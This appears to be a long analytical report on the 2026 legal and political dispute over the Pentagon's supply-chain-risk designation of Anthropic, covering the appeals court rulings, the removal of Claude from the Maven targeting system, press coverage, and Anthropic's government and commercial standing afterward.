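The majority's reasoning is somewhat circular. It treated Hegseth's rejection of Anthropic's objections in June as evidence that the same objections would have failed in March, but he was judging objections to his own decision, which he had publicly called final in February. Although courts usually presume that officials consider objections honestly, and sending the case back in September might only have produced the same answer, an official is easier to persuade before he has committed himself in public.

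The due process claim failed for a similar reason. Katsas held that because the Pentagon had needed to move quickly, it could exclude Anthropic first and hear from it afterward. In his view, the company got prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion.

He agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. The free speech claim failed because he found that the refused contract term, not the advocacy, caused the exclusion.

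The February ultimatum supports Katsas, but he also made the question simpler by describing the speech as support for regulation, which is easy to separate from a contract negotiation. Lin had focused on Anthropic's public argument with the Pentagon about these particular terms. That argument is much harder to separate from the refusal, because Amodei's February 26 statement was both a refusal and a public criticism.

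### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson disagreed with the majority about what the statute means. According to CCIA's analysis, her dissent dealt only with that issue, so she gave no view on the constitutional claims. She reached the opposite result using the same rules for reading statutes as the majority, along with the law's legislative history.

Henderson's argument starts with the words around "manipulate". The word can describe a pilot working the controls of a plane or a con artist deceiving a victim, so its meaning depends on context. In this law, it ends a list that starts with sabotage and malicious functions. In Henderson's view, the earlier items show that Congress meant the second sense. She concluded that the law covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means".

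She found that the law's history also supported the same conclusion, because Congress had passed it to deal with supply-chain dangers from "nefarious actors". Frazier (2026) makes a similar criticism of the majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*. He says it relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words show that it had different threats in mind.

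Henderson then pointed out that under the majority's reading, which she called a "sterilized definition", a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon dislikes would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Her point is a good one, because Congress told officials to assess how likely a supplier is to do something harmful. If enforcing an ordinary contract term counts as the harmful act, officials have nothing to assess, since the supplier has already told them it will enforce the term.

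She also worried that any company replacing Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She didn't think Congress had given the Pentagon that power over "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" on its product.

The majority has a respectable answer based on the text. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, so it knew how to require a bad motive and didn't for the others. Henderson's test could also miss real dangers. A supplier might openly threaten to cripple its product during a war unless the Pentagon paid more. Nobody would be deceived, but it's hard to believe that Congress wanted to leave the Pentagon helpless against that supplier.

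Still, her reading fits the whole sentence more naturally. If "manipulate" just means "control", Congress had little reason to mention sabotage or malicious functions, since anyone who does those things is also controlling the product. The supplier making threats is a difficult case for her, but the threats could probably count as attempted sabotage. The majority's reading has a bigger problem, because nearly every software company controls what its product will and won't do.

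### The two courts compared

| | Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Actions under review | Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation | The Section 4713 designation and the refusal to reconsider it |
| Definition of the risk | An adversary covertly sabotages or subverts a system | Any person controls a product so that it denies a function; no bad motive needed |
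| Evidence considered | The Pentagon's record, officials' public statements, and Michael's March 4 email | The Pentagon's record, including earlier refusals by Claude and doubt over the operation abroad |
| The government's motive | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | To exclude a supplier that had refused an essential contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had it before the decision | Notice afterward was enough |
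| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The two courts reached different results on the supply-chain question because they applied different statutes. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower Section 3252, so both courts could be right about the statutes they applied.

The statutes explain less of the difference between Lin and Katsas on free speech. Lin reviewed a wider set of actions, while Katsas reviewed only the Pentagon's own purchasing. A judge could reasonably find retaliation in the actions as a whole and be less sure about one part of them.

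But Hegseth made both designations on the same day, and the Michael memo supported both. Lin called the memo's security reasons a pretext, while the majority accepted them. The two courts also disagreed about whether Hegseth had needed to act before hearing from Anthropic. The First and Fifth Amendments apply the same way whichever procurement statute is used, so the judges disagreed about the same events when they considered motive and notice.

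Lin and the majority differed largely in how far they were willing to look behind an official explanation. Lin looked closely at the order of events and at officials' own words. The majority started from deference and asked whether the Pentagon's explanation had enough support. According to a case summary for the D.C. Circuit, the majority's view was that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" because weighing the risks of a new technology was his job.

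Neither ruling binds the other court. The Ninth Circuit could uphold Lin's findings on retaliation while the D.C. Circuit's findings also stand, which would give the Supreme Court a good reason to take the dispute.

### What it means for other suppliers

CCIA was one of four trade associations that supported Anthropic in court. Burke Kappler, its deputy director for litigation, wrote that the majority had turned a protection against foreign cyber espionage into a "potentially coercive mechanism" for government purchasing. He worries that any supplier with rules about how customers use its product could now count as a supply-chain risk.

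Taken literally, the majority's definition does reach that far. It would cover a company that sells mapping software with a license for 500 users. The program locks out user 501, so the company controls its product in a way that declines to allow a function. OpenAI's filters are a more serious example. They fit the definition better than Anthropic's two limits did, because they can block a task that the Pentagon wants done. The Pentagon accepted the filters in OpenAI's contract and shows no sign of wanting to exclude the company. But if that changed, OpenAI would have trouble arguing that the law didn't cover it.

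Section 4713 gives this power to heads of agencies generally, so a civilian department could also try to use it against a supplier whose terms it disliked.

Supporters of the ruling reply that intent is the wrong test, as Thayer had already argued against Lin's decision. In his brief to the D.C. Circuit, he also said that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to fight wars. Eastman (2026) wrote in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* that the Pentagon doesn't have to rely on a company whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

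The statute's other requirements also protect some suppliers. The mapping company, for example, is in no real danger, because no official could plausibly call its license limit a threat to national security.

This reply handles the silly cases better than the serious ones. A supplier's restriction that does affect military work meets the definition almost automatically, and the majority made the remaining safeguards fairly easy to satisfy. An agency can choose a total ban because it's simpler, and can hear the supplier's objections after acting. Thayer and Eastman are right that the Pentagon shouldn't have to depend on terms it dislikes, but it can usually avoid those terms without declaring the supplier a security risk.

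Lawyers quickly began advising contractors on the ruling. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested that companies may become more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. This could happen even though the majority found that speech wasn't the reason for the exclusion, because a contractor can't be sure that a future defense secretary will keep speech out of such decisions. According to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Stopping entirely would go well beyond what the designation requires.

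### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel, or all the D.C. Circuit's active judges sitting together (known as "en banc"), to rehear the case. The petition said the majority had decided "questions of exceptional importance" and had contradicted the Supreme Court, earlier D.C. Circuit decisions and Lin. It made four arguments, set out in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026):

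- The majority's reading of the statute gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility.
- Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required, and the majority was wrong to call this harmless.
- The D.C. Circuit's own precedents require notice before a national security designation unless the government shows a particular need to delay it.
- The majority found no retaliation in spite of Hegseth's own words, among them "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "defective altruism".

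The due process argument may be the easiest for other judges to accept, because they could correct the majority without taking a position on military AI. Anthropic said it had received less protection than "purported foreign terrorist organizations". The comparison has some basis, since the D.C. Circuit held in 2001 that the State Department should normally give an organization notice and a chance to respond before designating it a foreign terrorist group.

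If Anthropic wins only on notice, little might change, since the Pentagon could hear its objections and designate it again. Winning on the meaning of "manipulate" would help the company much more. It would probably put Anthropic outside the statute altogether, because the government has never shown that the company deceived it about what Claude does.

The full D.C. Circuit rehears very few cases. A majority of the active judges must vote for a rehearing, and they usually leave panel decisions alone even when they disagree with them. Morse nevertheless expected them to take this case, because the full court had reversed panel rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases in eight years isn't much of a pattern, but Anthropic also has a dissent from a Republican appointee, a conflicting decision from another federal court, and a full court on which most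 of the active judges are Democratic appointees. Conditions for a rehearing are rarely better, though Anthropic could still easily lose the vote.

The Pentagon declined to comment on the petition. By early December the court had apparently not ruled on it. If the judges agree to a rehearing, they would ordinarily set aside the panel's judgment, but the designation would stay in force unless they also suspended it. Anthropic could also ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

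## The removal of Claude from Pentagon systems

In the post announcing the designation, Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider, as Bloomberg reported in *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The change took a little over seven months. The United States attacked Iran the day after his post, and its military reportedly used Claude in that war while officials worked to remove it.

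### What Claude did in Maven

Much of the military's use of Claude was through the Maven Smart System, which puts satellite images, drone video, radar tracks and intelligence reports on a single map. An officer can select a possible target on the map, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* In 2024 Central Command, which directs US operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into it. By September 2026 Maven had more than 100,000 users, as Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

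Maven's computer-vision models pick out vehicles and buildings in images. A language model lets analysts ask questions in ordinary English, summarizes documents, and looks for patterns in thousands of those detections. Palantir connected Claude to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which can work with models from different companies. But Claude was at first the only model available on the classified networks.

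An unnamed intelligence official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) described Claude as an add-on that helps Maven's other parts work together and doesn't recommend targets itself. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon policy adviser, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that it was more like a chatbot than an agent and wasn't connected to anything that could fire a weapon. These accounts are compatible, since a program that only sorts and summarizes information can still save a planning staff a lot of time.

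### Reported use in Venezuela and Iran

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that the military reportedly used Claude in the January 3 operation that captured Nicolás Maduro. Claude's role in the operation is not public. A senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir about the raid in a way that implied disapproval because "people were shot". Anthropic denied this in the same article, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), saying it had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, or with its partners beyond routine technical matters.

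Senior officials have said openly that Maven helped identify top-priority targets in the war on Iran and choose weapons for them (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Most of the information about Claude's share of that work comes from anonymous sources. Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). Two people told the *Washington Post* that Claude would stay in use until a replacement was ready (McNamee, *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*).

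On March 17 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, came close to confirming that the military was using Claude in its Iran operations. He said the Pentagon would need more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use there, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Headlines about the military using a "banned" model were a little misleading, because President Trump's order gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out.

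Some reports also credited Claude with more than the evidence supports. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* stated that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to CSIS, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but that figure doesn't show how the military chose them. Intelligence staff build databases of possible targets from satellite images and intercepted signals, so Claude may not have found them all. It may have found some, if the *Journal* is right about "target identification".

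### The Minab school strike

One of the first day's strikes hit a primary school in Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and other estimates go up to 175. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several news organizations concluded that the missile was probably an American-made Tomahawk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October.

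Most of what has come out about the school strike concerns outdated data. Defense One wrote that the school building belonged to a neighboring Iranian base until it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. In March, people who spoke to Semafor blamed human error (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*).

By September, investigators had found that American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system with no link to the main military intelligence database. They also found that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Both findings appear in 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting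 gaps in it. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

Nobody has shown publicly that Claude had any part in this. A recommendation from Maven could have come from a component other than Claude. No model could have flagged the 2019 note without receiving it. A model with good satellite images might, however, have detected the school's brightly colored walls and soccer field, which were visible by 2018. The military has also made similar mistakes without Claude. Lawfare cited an August 2021 strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

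Anthropic had no way of knowing either. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," Dario Amodei told Bloomberg in June. He added that Anthropic's principle was that a human makes the final decision, and that he thought the military had obeyed it here. The Next Web objected that he couldn't know this without knowing how the military used the model. That's right, but Amodei did say "I think", and his guess was reasonable. David Petraeus, a retired general, made the same guess in October.

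It is less clear how meaningful a human decision is at Maven's speed. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, said in June, "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" According to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that planning 1,000 strikes in one day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. That is about 14 seconds per strike. Sankar denied that AI picks the targets, and other people may check them before or after the planning. But a reviewer working near that pace would have little chance of discovering that a military building had become a school.

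### Why Claude was hard to replace

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it is "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". Changing nearly everything around the model takes longer.

A new model needs permission before it can run on a classified network. Emil Michael said the Pentagon had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and that he couldn't just turn on a few others, because connecting them to protected systems takes a lot of work. Joe Saunders, who runs a security company that sells to the government, estimated in March that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026).

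Developers then have to rebuild whatever depends on the old model. Two people familiar with Maven said it used prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code. For example, an analyst might have a workflow that pulls every sighting of a missile launcher from the night's reports, converts the locations to map coordinates, removes duplicates and drafts a summary. Its instructions would reflect months of learning what Claude tends to get wrong. A different model might treat two launchers on the same road as one sighting, and the summary would then omit a launcher with no obvious sign of the error.

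Small differences in reliability compound over several steps. If each of those five steps works 98% of the time and failures are independent, the whole workflow succeeds about 90% of the time, compared with about 77% if each step works 95% of the time. These numbers are hypothetical, and the new model might well be better, but the Pentagon can't know that without retesting each workflow.

Users also need time to adjust. Kahn worried that people would keep checking for Claude's familiar mistakes while its replacement made new ones. She expected the risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, to be slightly higher early in the changeover.

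### From the removal order to October

In March, Air Force Times carried a Reuters report that some Pentagon staff were "slow-rolling" the removal of Claude because they were still building workflows with it. One official said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this", and that some were using Excel to search large datasets by hand, a job Claude had done before. An IT contractor called Claude "the best" and said Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Another senior official, however, said developers shouldn't rely on a single tool.

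The Marine Corps moved faster than most. Colonel Arlon Smith said on March 20 that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven, as Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

The Pentagon had extended its 180-day deadline to September 29. About 90% of the classified work had been moved by September 10, and Michael told Vincent and other reporters that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

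On October 5 the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had planned to finish removing them by the end of August but ran late because so many systems contained Claude, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's story. It finished close to the revised deadline.

If Maven had moved off Claude months before September, as Michael said, the switch was much faster than Saunders expected. One possible reason is that Palantir had designed its platform to work with several models, so less of it needed new approval. Officials may also have shortened or waived some of the testing, as Hegseth's January memorandum encouraged. The Pentagon hasn't explained which it was, and the difference matters because the software helps choose targets.

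Sankar said on October 11 that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact. He said that people building AI applications choose among models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. According to the Korean summary of the BBC's story, use of OpenAI's tools in particular was growing. That fits Michael's claim that Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude.

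Both men had an interest in calling the change a success, since Michael was responsible for it and Palantir sells the platform. Neither offered test results. The total cost is not public, but Saunders called it "substantial" and one source said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software.

On October 26, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the Pentagon was reportedly struggling to remove Claude from critical systems, and that it was still unclear whether it had found an adequate replacement. The reports they linked to about the struggle date from March, so they are weak evidence against what the Pentagon said in October. Their doubt about the replacements' quality is harder to dismiss without a published comparison.

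### Fear of sabotage or an ordinary handover

The months of continued use can seem to show that officials never believed Claude was dangerous. Hegseth let Central Command use it on the first day of a war, which was a strange risk to take if he thought Anthropic might cripple the model during wartime.

How much this proves depends on which danger the government had in mind. On March 17, Michael warned that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. The same day, Stanley said the Pentagon couldn't begin replacing Claude in the Iran operations for more than a month. It's difficult to believe that the Pentagon took Michael's warning at face value and kept using Claude.

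The slow removal is much weaker evidence about the government's later theory, that Anthropic might poison a future version. Someone who feared that could sensibly keep the version the Pentagon had already tested and refuse new ones. The Pentagon did go without updates in April, though perhaps only because relations had broken down.

An ordinary change of supplier explains more of the evidence. Nearly two weeks before the designation, the senior official who spoke to Axios said that cutting off Anthropic would require "an orderly replacement" and conceded that the other companies were "just behind" in specialized government applications. Hegseth then gave Anthropic six months to carry out the handover, which would be unusual if the Pentagon suspected the company of sabotage.

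Still, the Pentagon's dependence on Claude would have made the removal slow whatever officials feared, so the delay alone can't show that Hegseth acted in bad faith. But officials who distrusted Claude would at least have had reason to watch it closely until they could replace it. Apart from an audit of its existing Anthropic software, the Pentagon has described no special precautions with Claude during those months, though it might well have kept them secret.

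### No known return by December

In March, some officials and contractors were considering ways to remove Claude that would let them restore it quickly. One federal agency's chief information officer was delaying the phase-out, hoping for a settlement before the deadline.

Anthropic and the Pentagon did not reach a settlement. Around the start of September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", but Michael responded that the company was still a supply-chain risk, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). Three weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation.

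By early December there were no public reports of Claude returning to Maven or any other Pentagon system. It is unclear whether the Pentagon's October account covered the National Security Agency and its reported use of Mythos.

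## Did the exclusion isolate Anthropic?

The Pentagon left Anthropic out of the May agreements and stopped using Claude in the fall. But the company kept most of its civilian government customers, had considerable support in the AI industry and grew very quickly. Some early news reports gave a different impression.

### The coverage of May 1 to 6

Several headlines presented the exclusion as something the Pentagon had done to Anthropic, including AFP's *Pentagon signs classified AI deals with tech giants, snubs Anthropic* (2026), Military Times' *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) and CNN's *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* (Valinsky). Dawn, in Pakistan, ran Reuters' story under a more neutral headline, *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* (2026), and Martin's headline for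 DW also ended with "but not Anthropic". The full headline of the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) ended with "after Anthropic fallout".

Other editors left Anthropic out of the headline. The Associated Press titled its story *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026), according to CSET, and the Altoona Mirror, a local paper, printed the AP text as *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026). The Miami Herald ran a New York Times story as *Pentagon makes deals with AI companies to expand classified work*.

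| Report | How it described Anthropic's absence | What it said about the reasons or prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, in Altoona Mirror | "Notably absent" | A public and legal fight over ethics and safety in war |
| Reuters, in Dawn | "Notably excludes" | A dispute over guardrails; the Pentagon had depended too much on Anthropic |
| AFP | "Pointedly excludes" | The same dispute, though tensions had been easing |
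| Noury, Military Times | "Notably absent" | Anthropic refused unrestricted access to Claude |
| Valinsky, CNN | "Not included" | Anthropic insisted on guardrails; the deals might give the administration leverage |
| Martin, DW | "Notably left out" | Safety restrictions; the government might lift the blacklisting |
| New York Times, in Miami Herald | Anthropic had "resisted" the Pentagon's standard | Officials hoped the deals would make it give way |
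| Washington Examiner | A deal with it "fell through" | Dario Amodei's concerns about autonomous warfare |

All eight connected the absence with the argument over limits on use. Their wording differs mainly in who seems responsible. "Snubs" and "freezes out" make the exclusion sound like the Pentagon's decision, while Reuters' *Anthropic Remains Lone Holdout As Pentagon Signs Up Seven AI Firms* (2026) makes it sound like Anthropic's. Both are partly right, since Anthropic refused the "any lawful use" clause and the Pentagon then chose to designate it a supply-chain risk and buy elsewhere. "Fell through" is more misleading because it suggests that a deal never took effect, when Claude had been running on classified networks for well over a year.

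An editor at the website that republished the Reuters story probably wrote "lone holdout", since the phrase doesn't appear in the text and Dawn ran almost the same text under its own headline. The phrase is accurate if it refers to the four AI developers that signed Pentagon agreements in July 2025, of which only Anthropic was missing in May.

GigaLaw's *Seven AI Companies Agree to Deploy Tech on Pentagon Networks*, a May 6 item in a legal news digest, described Anthropic as "increasingly isolated." The item doesn't name the outlet whose reporting it summarizes, so the phrase may have appeared earlier elsewhere. None of the eight reports in the table uses the phrase.

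If Anthropic was becoming isolated, most of that happened before the May announcement. OpenAI confirmed to the Associated Press that its agreement was the one it had made public around the start of March. xAI's deal was even older, and Google had signed four days before the announcement. Most of the other companies supply infrastructure, and the New York Times judged the cloud deals less significant than the agreements with the developers whose models the Pentagon would use.

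The Next Web read the event differently. Its article *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon's terms*, whose headline continued, "The one that refused is worth $900 billion," called the commercial consequences for Anthropic "negligible" so far. It said the precedent mattered more, because if an AI company limited military use, the Pentagon would replace it with one that didn't.

The Next Web described Anthropic's business more accurately than the talk of isolation did, but it overstated how much the other companies had conceded. It wrote that all of them had accepted terms without the restrictions Anthropic wanted. People briefed on the negotiations told the New York Times that at least some had received safeguards similar to the ones Anthropic sought on drones and surveillance. OpenAI's published terms at least partly support the Times's account.

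The New York Times also reported that defense officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections to the "any lawful use" standard. This is the most direct published evidence that the Pentagon meant the announcement partly as pressure. If so, the pressure had produced no announced settlement by December.

None of the eight reports explained Anthropic's unusual legal position. The company was barred from one part of the government but free to sell to the rest, because Judge Lin had blocked one designation and the other was still in force. CNN mentioned Lin's order but not the D.C. Circuit's refusal to suspend the second designation. Reuters reported that the Pentagon and its contractors were barred from using Claude, but didn't mention Lin's order.

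### Pentagon contracts

The reports that described Anthropic as shut out were right about Pentagon contracts. In mid-June Pete Hegseth posted that three months earlier his department had "kicked Anthropic out of our building—forever". The next day, according to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models. It moved the rest in the fall.

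"Forever" was premature on May 1 and may still be, because a later defense secretary could lift the designation and Anthropic was still trying to overturn it in court. Several reporters mentioned signs of improving relations in May, but these did not lead to Anthropic's return.

The National Security Agency (NSA) was the main exception. The New York Times reported on May 1 that military and intelligence agencies still used Anthropic's older models every day and were testing how well the new Mythos model found exploitable flaws. On June 23, however, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that some of the agency could no longer use the newer version. The word "parts" suggests that others in the agency kept it.

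### The rest of the government

Relations with the White House had started to improve two weeks before the May announcement. On April 17 Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and other senior officials met Amodei there. Trump, who had called Anthropic's people "nut jobs" in February, told CNBC afterward that a deal was "possible" and said, "I like high-IQ people, and they definitely have high IQs."

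Mythos was a large part of the reason. Anthropic had withheld it from public release and given selected organizations early access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix vulnerabilities in their systems before attackers found them. White House officials were impressed and worried, according to the New York Times. They wanted a compromise that would end the feud with the Pentagon, or at least let other agencies work with Anthropic. They were also resisting the company's plan to share Mythos with dozens more companies because they feared wider access would help hackers.

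Both attitudes continued through June. Early that month, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, received full access to a preview of Mythos. DiMolfetta (2026) wrote in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that a week later, the White House still hadn't told the agency clearly how to use the model. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that other agencies also wanted Mythos and were waiting for guidance.

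On June 12 the government, citing national security, imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all its customers, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The company sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the order. Two weeks later the government partly reversed it and let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American organizations, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026).

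This was a serious blow, in some ways worse than losing the Pentagon as a customer, because it affected every customer of the two models. But it doesn't fit the idea of isolation well. The stated concern was how dangerous the models might be in the wrong hands, not the terms on which Anthropic would sell them to the military. The government was trying to control technology it considered important, which meant dealing with Anthropic constantly. Reporters could not have foreseen the episode on May 1, although the New York Times had noticed the worries behind it.

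By September the administration was openly divided. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Axios, "We trust Anthropic," and said the company was "back on the right side". The next day, Emil Michael insisted that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, also reported that Anthropic had been giving its co-founder Tom Brown a larger role in dealing with the White House. Personality differences under Amodei's leadership had made the earlier clash worse. Brown's larger role may have helped, though the White House also had practical reasons to want Mythos.

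The clearest sign of recovery came on October 27, when Anthropic announced a new agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which had suspended its models within hours of Trump's February post. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) describes a 40 percent discount for federal, state, local, tribal and territorial governments, with no minimum purchase. Anthropic said that about 500 government organizations in the United States were using Claude, that use by federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year, and that weekly users of its government product had increased about eightfold since February.

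These are the seller's own figures, and without the starting numbers it's hard to tell how large the growth was. The count of 500 also combines federal agencies with state and local ones, some of which had good reason to ignore the federal government's dispute with Anthropic. California's state government, for example, partnered with the company as part of Governor Gavin Newsom's effort to make the state a testing ground for AI in government, according to *Newsom bets California government on Anthropic AI* (Chakraborty, 2026).

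The agreement itself is stronger evidence, because Lin's orders stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's ban but didn't oblige the GSA to arrange a discount or anyone else to buy Claude. Anthropic estimated that the government would save $1 billion. If all of that comes from the 40 percent discount, buyers would pay $1.5 billion for services with a list price of $2.5 billion. That $1.5 billion would be more than seven times the ceiling of the Pentagon contract, but Anthropic didn't say how many years its estimate covers, and buyers may use less than it assumes.

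Anthropic also said in the announcement that a federal security team, which it didn't name, had used Mythos to find and fix a flaw in about two days. The flaw could have let an attacker take over a critical system, and a human tester had missed it a month earlier.

In May the New York Times predicted that the government was "all but certain" to roll back Trump's order to stop using Anthropic. The prediction proved right in practice for civilian agencies, although Lin had already stopped them in March from enforcing the order.

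### The rest of the AI industry

Anthropic was less isolated among the industry's employees than among its companies. As the Pentagon's February deadline approached, more than 300 Google employees and more than 60 OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to take the same position as Anthropic, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Blacklisted, OpenAI Welcomed*. Both companies still signed agreements with the Pentagon.

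The Pentagon had worried about this kind of sympathy. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reported that officials believed Amodei's public refusal was aimed partly at engineers in rival companies and might "poison the well" for the Pentagon's later dealings with them. They thought he should have walked away more quietly if he didn't want the work. This suggests officials feared Anthropic would attract too many allies, at least among the people who build the models.

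The court cases brought Anthropic more support. The fifteen outside briefs filed for it in the D.C. Circuit came from well beyond the AI industry. The support of retired senior officers is perhaps the most telling, since they are hard to dismiss as technology workers who dislike the military.

Filing a brief in support of Anthropic did not necessarily mean supporting its two limits, though. People who file briefs choose to take part, so the fifteen aren't a representative sample. Many supporters were also defending their own interests. The trade associations worried that the government could use the same law against their members, and a company can share that worry and still willingly sign an "any lawful use" clause. OpenAI did almost this when it opposed the designation and took the contract.

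The industry objected to how the Pentagon punished Anthropic, but the other large developers would not turn down the work, and their decision mattered more in practice. If Google, OpenAI and xAI had all refused the clause in February, the Pentagon would have had no comparable American models to replace Claude with, and Hegseth would have found it much harder to carry out his threat to cut Anthropic off. The open letter's signers could not change the developers' decision because they didn't control the contracts.

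Anthropic's business ties with companies that signed the Pentagon's May agreements survived the dispute. By early June it had secured large amounts of computing power from Amazon and Google and was renting a data center tied to Elon Musk's businesses, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. Amazon, Google and Musk's SpaceX were all part of the agreements. Early reports listed them as companies that had signed when Anthropic would not, but didn't mention that some of them were helping to keep Claude running.

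### Revenue and valuation

The Pentagon contract was never a large part of Anthropic's revenue. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) put the contract's ceiling at $200 million and Anthropic's annual revenue at $14 billion, a ratio of about 1.4 percent. The real share was smaller, because the ceiling covered two years and the Pentagon hadn't promised to spend it all.

The greater danger was losing other customers. A supply-chain designation would require companies that work for the Pentagon to certify that they didn't use Claude in that work, and Anthropic had said that eight of the ten biggest American companies were customers. Anthropic therefore told Lin that it might lose 50 to 100 percent of its defense-related revenue, and billions of dollars overall in 2026.

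Anthropic's later results look nothing like those of an isolated company. The June figures in the table come from Particle News, and the half-year revenue comes from Channelchek's *Anthropic Files for IPO as Revenue Surges to $16.3 Billion*.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue | About $14 billion, February 2026 | $47 billion, early June 2026 |
| Revenue for January to June | About $1.2 billion, 2025 | $16.3 billion, 2026 |
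| Valuation | $380 billion, February 2026 | About $965 billion, early June 2026 |

Annualized revenue projects a company's recent sales over a full year, so it exaggerates what a fast-growing company has collected. But the half-year figure doesn't have this problem, and it is nearly 14 times the one for 2025.

Anthropic's forecast could still have been right despite these numbers. The company was predicting what would happen if no court stepped in, and Lin blocked the most damaging measures 17 days after it sued. Nobody knows how many customers would have left if Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity had stood. Anthropic also lost business, including Food and Drug Administration work that one partner moved to a competing model.

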